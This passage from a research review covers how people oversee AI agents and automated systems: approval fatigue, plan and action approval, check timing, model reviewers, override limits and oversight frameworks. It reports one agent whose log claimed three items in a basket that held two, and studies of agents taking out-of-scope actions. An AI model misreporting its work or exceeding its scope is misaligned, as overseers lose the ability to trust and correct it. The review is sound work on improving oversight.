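In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. Most of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found supervising agents demanding even when their workload had fallen. The paper hypothesizes that this strain leads developers to approve code they don't fully understand, but it doesn't test this.

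Fatigue may do more harm by leading people to turn off approval prompts than by making them approve carelessly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking setup script also approves whatever code it contains. These reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how risky either habit is.

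### Does getting involved improve the result?

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested plan approval and per-action approval separately and together. They assigned 248 people to four groups and gave everyone the same six tasks in a simulation, including currency exchange, setting an alarm and planning a trip. One group could edit the agent's plan before the agent started. A second could approve each action, give feedback or choose a different action. A third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. Participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and correct result.

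| Share of tasks completed correctly | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange (faulty plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan, errors in execution) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Overall, involvement made no significant difference to success, because its effects varied by task. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so one transaction never happened. People who could only approve actions couldn't add it. Editing the plan helped a few people in that task, but it did harm in the alarm task, where the plan was already right. In the Japan task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervising its actions helped significantly, but more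 than three-quarters of the people who did so still got a wrong result.

People were willing to intervene. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one, and of the 124 who could intervene in the agent's actions, 114 did so at least once. But they had trouble knowing when a change would help, as in the Zurich experiment on maths predictions.

Involvement didn't significantly change people's trust in the agent or make it more accurate. He and colleagues scored trust in a plan as accurate if the person trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Scores were about 50% in all four groups. This measure is harsh, because one flawed plan, for paying a credit-card bill, still produced the right result 78% of the time without human help. Trust was more clearly misplaced in the currency task, where at least 80% of those who couldn't edit the plan trusted it, though it never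 worked for them. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' tidiness and plausibility misled people.

Taking part in a stage also made people less confident in it, whereas people in Zurich became more confident when they were allowed to adjust predictions. This may be because editing a plan is much harder than changing a number. Participants involved in both stages reported a heavier mental load.

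The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its success rates are out of date. The finding that people made good plans worse may remain relevant for longer, because if agents now produce good plans more often, users have fewer faults to fix and more opportunities to do damage.

### How often should the agent stop to ask?

Checking less often saves the user time, but the agent may have to redo more work after a mistake. Suppose an agent carries out ten steps of 20 seconds each and makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, which takes 180 seconds. If the user also checks after step 5, the agent redoes only four steps, which takes 80 seconds. But if the mistake comes at step 9, the user finds nothing wrong after step 5, and the extra check only takes time.

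*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that chooses when an agent should ask the user to check its work. The model uses the chance that each step goes right and the time needed to confirm the work so far, find an error and redo the steps after it. It works backwards from the final step to find the set of checks with the lowest expected time.

In an experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task once with the model's scheduled checks and once with a check only at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Consistent with the calculation above, scheduled checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it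 came late.

This is good evidence that checking only at the end wastes time when an agent often fails. The researchers assumed the agent would get each step right 87.5% to 93% of the time, which gives it about a one-in-three chance of finishing a task without a mistake. Under the same model, a more reliable agent would need fewer checks.

The study is less informative about approval fatigue because it didn't test approval of every step, and six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had little chance to grow complacent. It also counted only time, but an agent that deletes the wrong file or emails the wrong person can do harm that redoing the task won't fix. Zhou and colleagues suggest that high-stakes actions may need a compulsory check however reliable the agent is.

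### Can a better interface help people find errors?

Stopping an agent at the right moment is useful only if the user can then see what went wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, a system for joint control of a web-browsing agent. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, and approve actions that can't be undone.

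Twelve employees of a large technology firm first tried an agent on three tasks at once. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, the person and agent together got 16 wrong. They failed one of nine attempts to order a pizza, but ten of 12 attempts to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In the failed pizza order, the agent recorded in its log that it had put three items in the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket held only two.

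The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right, by about 0.85 standard deviations. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. The sample was tiny, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. Still, the result suggests that an interface shouldn't be judged by how quickly or confidently people use it.

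### Does a second overseer change how closely users check?

Another AI model increasingly serves as an agent's second overseer, alongside the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that review by a model is often the only alternative to asking the user that commercial agents offer. The model approves some actions without asking the user, which could leave the user with more attention for the rest or encourage them to stop worrying.

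*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to measuring how people intervene. 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The assistant asked one group to approve every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that were out of scope. A third group wrote rules in advance for which kinds of action the assistant could take, had to ask about or could never take.

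| Arrangement | People | Average prompts | Out-of-scope actions approved when asked | Out-of-scope actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 34 | 18 | 40% | 40% |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 10 | 46% | 46% |
| User writes rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 67% | 60% |

The 6-point gap between the first two groups could be due to chance, even if we treat every decision as independent, so the model's review had no clear effect on how often people approved out-of-scope actions. This is a little disappointing, because users who treated a referral as a warning should have refused more often. Seven of the ten actions the model referred were out of scope, compared with seven of 18 when people saw every action.

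Users who had the model may still have looked more closely at each prompt. Dividing each group's average time by its number of prompts gives about 12 seconds per prompt with the model and 8 seconds without it. But the model had removed some of the routine actions, so the remaining prompts may have needed more thought.

The group that wrote its own rules let through the most. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they usually said yes. People may have relaxed because they felt they had already dealt with the risk, but the study didn't test this. Yan also recruited extra people for this group alone, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

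Approving an out-of-scope action was sometimes reasonable. More than 80% of people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Participants also had no real money or messages at risk.

The study also can't show what happens when the model misses an out-of-scope action, because in the study the model referred every such action to the user. A real reviewer will miss some, and then only a user who is still watching can intervene. Anthropic warns that its model reviewer is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high.

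No experiment appears to have added a second human alongside someone supervising an agent. In earlier research, people checked less when a silent partner was also checking, but overrode an AI more when they could see another person's opinion. Software teams may be especially prone to checking less, because a colleague often reviews the finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends that teams treat code review and approval of the agent's actions as separate checks. That seems right, since a colleague who reviews the code the next day is too late to stop the agent from deleting a database.

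## How should override rights and interfaces be designed?

When a single mistake does little harm, the best-supported rule is to let people override only a few outputs at a time, so they have to choose the overrides they feel surest about. This rule would be dangerous for a system that can fail many times at once or do irreversible harm. The evidence on interfaces is more mixed. In one pair of experiments, asking people to judge a case before seeing the machine's answer did little to protect their final decisions. A signal that prevented needless interventions also prevented some useful ones.

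### Two overrides per machine

The strongest field test comes from a Chinese company that manages more than 59,000 smart vending machines and about 4,000 products, and uses software to decide how much of each product to restock. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three rules. Some could not override the software, some could override it freely, and some could only reduce its quantities, for at most two products per machine.

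Free overrides cut inventory by 1.95%, but they also cut sales by 1.19%. Limited overrides cut inventory by 1.28% without harming sales.

Lost sales usually cost far more than spare stock. Suppose a company sells goods worth 100 million yuan a month at a 30% margin and holds 50 million yuan of stock, which costs 20% of its value a year to hold. Free overrides would save it about 16,000 yuan a month in holding costs but lose it about 360,000 yuan in margin. Limited overrides would save about 11,000 yuan without losing any margin. In this example, limiting overrides is much better than allowing them freely but only slightly better than allowing none.

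The limit seems to have led workers to choose better overrides and make fewer of them. The limited group reduced inventory by about two-thirds as much as the free group. If its overrides had been no better chosen, its sales should have fallen by about two-thirds as much, or 0.8%. Zhao and colleagues also estimated the effect of overriding in cases where the limit changed what workers did, and conclude that workers under the limit picked better products to override.

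Suppose a worker wants to cut the order for six products. A correct cut gains 1 yuan and a mistaken one loses 2 yuan, so a cut is worthwhile only if she has more than a two-in-three chance of being right. Her chances are 90%, 80%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 40%. If she makes all six cuts, she can expect to lose 1.2 yuan. If she makes only the best two, she can expect to gain 1.1 yuan. But two cuts picked at random would lose 0.4 yuan on average, so under a limit of two cuts she can expect a gain only if she can tell which ones are likely to be right.

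The participants in the Zurich experiment, who changed the worst estimates slightly less often than the others, might have gained little from such a limit. The vending workers gained most when they were experienced, when the product carried a high incentive, and when demand for it was in its growth stage. This roughly fits the idea that the limit works by drawing on workers' knowledge and effort. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, a personalised rule raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%, but they haven't reported trying it on workers.

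One possible reason free downward overrides lose sales is that people misread empty shelves. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines why staff order less than the software proposes after a product has sold out, and attributes this to "censorship bias". If a machine holds ten bottles and sells them all by noon, the records show ten sales, although customers might have bought twenty. A worker who treats ten as the true demand will order too few. That study concerned supermarkets, so it can't show that the vending workers made the same mistake.

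Choosing the best two overrides is easier when the worker can see all of a machine's products together than when cases arrive one at a time. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Flowler, 2026) models a caseworker who can make a fixed number of overrides over a fixed number of cases. She should override only when the gain exceeds the expected gain from saving that override for later.

Suppose a user has one override left and two cases to go. The automation's recommendation is right in half of all cases, and in the other half an override gains between 0 and 100 points, with every value equally likely. An override saved for the last case is worth 25 points on average, so she should use it on the first only if it gains more than 25. With three cases to go, the threshold for the first case rises to 39 points. If a few overrides bring very large gains and most bring little, she should be even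 more willing to wait.

Pokharel and colleagues looked for similar rationing in the records of homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers departed from the usual decision most often on Mondays and rarely at weekends, and their departures shifted with openings in scarce housing. This fits the model but doesn't test it well, because the researchers had to reconstruct the "recommendations" by training a decision tree on past decisions. They then counted any departure from the tree's prediction as an override.

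A company could also screen overrides by their likely quality. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, a researcher's summary of field experiments, reports that blocking all human changes to an algorithm's prices reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit. The changes that a model predicted would be useful did increase profit, so the summary proposes allowing those and blocking the rest. This could work better than a fixed limit, but it requires a second model to predict when people are right.

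### When a limit is dangerous

A limit on overrides works well only if serious errors are few and spread out. Suppose a nurse reviews 30 treatment plans a shift, one of which is wrong on average. She spots every error but may override only two plans per shift. If errors occur independently, the limit leaves about 10% of them uncorrected. Now suppose the software works perfectly for 29 shifts, and then a fault makes all 30 plans wrong on the next one. The average is still one error per shift, but the limit leaves 93% of errors uncorrected. Such clusters are a realistic worry, since a fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare software produced many wrong scores.

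A limit on overrides is also unsafe when a single missed error can be catastrophic. A vending worker who has run out of overrides leaves too many crisps in a machine, but a nurse who has run out might leave a patient with a lethal dose. Rationing overrides carefully doesn't solve this, because even a caseworker who follows the model perfectly lets through some errors she has noticed.

The obvious safeguard is to limit routine adjustments but never the power to refuse an output or stop the system. A request for a third override could also trigger a review, since it may be the first sign of a cluster. Both safeguards are inferences that the vending experiment did not test.

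Limiting the number of overrides has one advantage over limiting their size. A size cap, like the one Dietvorst and colleagues tested, prevents anyone from fully correcting a large error, but a worker with two overrides can still cut an order to zero.

### Removing options that the system considers unsafe

Designers can also restrict what people may choose when they intervene. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Don't blame me* with 274 people who watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. Each time, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and handed control to the participant. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, explains that the researchers offered six actions, such as landing or flying higher, because beginners couldn't have flown the drone themselves.

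Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all of them. Some could choose from all six actions. For others, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The correct action was always available in the first nine situations, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

People with one available action made better decisions in the first nine situations than the other groups, as expected, since that action was always right. They also decided faster. Cutting the options from six to two brought no significant improvement, even though random guesses should be right much more often with two. The AI may have removed mostly options that people would have avoided anyway and kept the wrong one they were likely to choose.

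After the final crash, people who had been limited to one action felt less responsible than the other groups, and felt they had known less and done less to cause the crash. People with two, four and six actions didn't differ significantly in how responsible they felt. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

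That conclusion is a little too favorable. In the final situation, people with two actions would crash whichever one they chose, yet they felt about as responsible as people with six. Faas and colleagues worry that designers might offer "pseudo-choices" of this kind. Such a design would make people feel responsible for an outcome they couldn't prevent, much like the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. People with several actions had also made more wrong choices in earlier situations, so some may have had those crashes in mind when they rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

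The experiment provides little evidence about whether people reject faulty support, because rejecting every available action couldn't save the drone and participants had no good reason to do it. They did so 22 times with one option, 11 times with two, 6 times with four and 11 times with six, out of about 700 decisions in each group. A better test would include situations in which the one remaining action is wrong and rejecting it avoids the crash.

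### Judging a case before seeing the machine's answer

An interface can ask users for their own judgement before showing them the output. This should help because the output influences how people think as well as what they conclude. Green cites research in which decision-makers unknowingly gave more weight to the factors an algorithm emphasised.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the idea in two experiments. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI also gave ratings, which matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

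Half the participants gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it. The other half did these steps in the opposite order.

| Share of participants who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: own judgement, AI's rating off screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| AI wrong: confirming or modifying the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| AI right in both cases: own judgement in both | 35.1% | 63.2% |

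The first and last rows show how strongly the AI's rating affected people, making their judgments worse when it was wrong and better when it was right. In both rows, the people who judged first hadn't yet seen the rating. The middle row is the fairer test of the design because it compares decisions people made while they could see the AI's wrong rating. People who judged first did 9 points better in that row, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

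Few people accepted the AI's wrong rating, but many of those who overrode it chose "medium", a compromise between that rating and the evidence. Among the 74 who judged first, 10 accepted the wrong rating and 32 gave the right answer, so the other 32 chose "medium". Of the 76 in the other group, 15 accepted it, 26 were right and 35 chose "medium". An override rate would count the "medium" answers as rejections of the AI's error, so both groups would look vigilant, with rates above 80%.

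In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine cases with clearer evidence than in the first. They rated guilt from 0 to 100, and the AI was wrong in three cases. When the AI was wrong and the statements pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing its rating gave an average of 18, compared with 28 for those who saw the rating first. When the AI was wrong and the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71, respectively. When the AI was right, the order made no significant difference to people's own judgements.

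Once again the benefit did not last, and judging first made almost no difference to the decision that would count. When people confirmed or modified the wrong ratings, 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others. These figures understate how often people got each case right, because someone who is right 68% of the time on each case will get all three right only about 31% of the time.

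Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with better results. In one, people who identified ingredients in a meal before seeing a wrong AI answer were more accurate and less likely to follow it. In the other, people predicting whether defendants would miss court or be arrested did best when they made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's.

The final screen may explain part of the difference. It let Agudo's participants confirm or modify the AI's rating but gave them no option to keep their own first answer. An interface that displayed both answers side by side, with the person's as the default, might preserve more of the benefit. Agudo and colleagues go further and suggest, without having tested it, that the AI should offer only a second opinion and a third person should resolve disagreements.

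Having a third person settle disagreements would be expensive. In the earlier example, where diagnostic software is right 90% of the time and a doctor is right 80% of the time, the two would disagree in 26 of every 100 cases. The third person would have to settle all 26, and would never see the two cases in which the software and the doctor agreed on a wrong answer.

Asking people for their judgment first may also make them more willing to follow the machine. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment at a beverage vending business whose workers were reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice. They became more willing when the algorithm used their forecasts. This is good if the combined forecast is better, but a worker may also stop questioning an output because she recognises her own opinion in it.

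### A signal that told operators to wait

In some jobs people intervene too often. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 people to remotely monitor three, five, seven or nine simulated automated vehicles on a screen, notice when one was stuck, and assign it to another operator. A timer showed how long each vehicle had been stationary, and a text message gave the reason it had stopped. After ten seconds, the border around the vehicle's video turned amber to show that the delay was expected to be temporary.

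The researchers left out the amber border for one long stop at the end of each session. Participants intervened significantly more often without it, both when the vehicle needed help and when it didn't. The researchers had expected them to miss more vehicles that needed help. Bogg and Birrell suggest that the border reassured people that the vehicle was aware of its situation. They call it a "double-edged sword" because it discouraged useful interventions along with needless ones.

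The experiment doesn't quite show how participants would have behaved if the signal had never existed. They had learned to expect amber after ten seconds, so its absence may have looked like a malfunction, which is a sensible reason to intervene. The trials without the signal also always came at the end of a session, when people may have been more impatient.

Participants also relied heavily on the text messages. They provided help in 92% of cases when the vehicle requested it, and left the vehicle alone in 94% of cases when it didn't. Relying on the messages works well if vehicles can detect their own problems. The car in the Tempe crash didn't detect the emergency until it was too late, and a reassuring message from such a car would make matters worse.

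People intervened more often during longer stops (a correlation of 0.83). Part of this was reasonable, since the stops that needed help were longer by design. But among stops that needed no help, those where people intervened averaged 30 seconds, compared with 19 for all such stops. More than half of the needless interventions came while passengers were getting in or out. Participants couldn't see the passengers' progress, and some suggested a camera inside the vehicle or updated messages.

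That suggestion seems better than a general signal of reassurance because it gives the operator evidence. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) similarly recommends that displays show current data beside past values and expectations. For example, a resting heart rate that sets off a hospital alarm may be normal for a marathon runner. The paper's fourteen guidelines draw on 120 articles and feedback from practitioners, but the researchers didn't test whether the guidelines improve overriding.

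### Five more design choices

An organisation should tell users what the supervisor checks and how many errors she catches. A clinic might write: "A doctor checks each plan for dangerous doses and drug interactions. She does not check whether your home readings are accurate. In our last test she caught 14 of 20 errors." This would help patients see when their own knowledge matters, such as when they know the cuff on their monitor was loose.

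This recommendation is an inference, because the experiments on claims of human involvement didn't test whether people use a supervisor's error rate sensibly. Existing systems may not even show the machine's own record. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a Catalan system that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Only 18% of the people it classed as high risk reoffended, but officials don't see this figure when they use the system. Disclosure also requires someone to measure the supervisor's performance, and small tests are imprecise. A score of 14 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate from about 48% to 85%.

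When two people watch the same system, the organisation should record and assess each person's check separately. In laboratory experiments, partners stopped loafing when they expected individual feedback, but applying this to real workplaces is an inference. The record should show what each person concluded, not just which screens they opened. Staff may feel watched and become reluctant to raise an alarm when unsure, so the assessment should count both missed errors and mistaken overrides.

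Asking users for their own judgement before they see the system's answer has had mixed results in tests, and it takes extra time. If a nurse needs two minutes to assess a case herself and 30 seconds to review a finished plan, judging first could add an hour to 30 cases. A clinic could reserve this step for serious decisions and a random sample of the rest. It suits a diagnosis or a dose better than the work of an AI agent, because a user who had to plan every step first would lose much of the benefit of delegating.

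A well-founded override should take no more effort than an acceptance. This is also an inference, based on people's incentive to accept an output when only rejecting it requires justification. RisCanvi has this imbalance. According to Agudo and colleagues, an official who changes its estimate needs another person to validate the change, and officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. The validation rule may contribute to that low rate, but nobody has isolated its effect. An agency could let staff choose a reason for an override from a short list, and also ask for reasons for a sample of acceptances. The drawback is that more unjustified overrides will get through.

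Making overrides easy is compatible with the vending machine limit. The limit restricts how many overrides a worker can make, but it doesn't make her best two harder to carry out, as requiring written reasons would. For frequent, low-stakes decisions, a few easy overrides therefore seem better than unlimited laborious ones.

Organisations should also insert known failures to measure what share of them people detect. Experiments on monitoring do this routinely, but its value in everyday work is an inference. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is wrong and a nurse checks 100 a week. She would see about five real errors a year, too few to measure her performance. Two planted errors a week would provide about 100 a year, enough to estimate a detection rate of 70% to within about 9 percentage points. They would also make failures more common, which might keep her more alert.

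The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the test will overstate how well the supervisor catches errors. They also take up her time, and a clinic would need a reliable way to remove any she missed before a patient received the plan. For AI agents, a test could insert a harmful request among the approval prompts, as long as approving it had no real effect.

### How these choices fit a wider framework

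*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a general framework for overseeing AI, developed after a seminar for researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. The framework separates the task, including the people who use the AI, from the oversight of that task. In this framework, oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a better standard than how often people intervene.

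According to the framework, overseers can monitor a system successfully only if they have information that is available, noticeable and possible to interpret. To intervene, they must be able to act, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness to do so. The intervention must also be feasible in the time available, and its drawbacks must be tolerable.

| Design choice | Evidence about overriding | Closest part of the framework |
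|---|---|---|
| Limit routine overrides | Tested in one large field experiment; emergency exceptions inferred | Feasibility of intervening |
| Remove unsafe options but leave a real choice | Tested, but mainly for felt responsibility | Capability to intervene |
| Show why a system is waiting | A waiting signal tested in one small simulation; richer updates inferred | Noticing and interpreting information |
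| Tell users what the supervisor checks and catches | Inferred | None |
| Record each person's check separately | Tested in the laboratory; inferred for workplaces | Capability, especially coordination |
| Ask for a first judgement | Tested, with mixed results | Interpreting information |
| Make justified overrides cheap | Inferred | Feasibility of intervening |
| Insert known failures | Inferred for everyday work | Evaluating oversight |

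The framework is useful for problems that one person can't solve by overriding single outputs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from two other kinds. In systemic oversight, specialists look for patterns across many cases and can retrain or suspend the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In their medical example, a radiologist corrects the AI's reading of one brain scan while a clinical safety officer looks for a decline in its performance over time. This arrangement would help with clustered errors, since a nurse who reached her override limit could alert someone with the authority to switch the software off.

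Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting who oversees what, which they tried on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, filling it in showed that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other. The template is a practical way to spot loafing before it happens, but they didn't measure whether clearer roles improved checking.

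The framework is less helpful when design choices compete. For example, a limit on overrides and an easier override process both concern feasibility, and the framework doesn't show which is better. Choosing between them takes evidence, such as the vending experiment, and a judgement about how much harm a missed error would do.

The template also barely covers how oversight changes the behaviour of the people who benefit from it. It includes questions about users' skills, authority, responsibilities and intentions, but none about what users believe the overseers do. A clinic could complete it without noticing that patients had stopped reading their treatment plans because a doctor signs them. The template could include questions about what users have been told about the oversight and whether they still catch errors that overseers miss.
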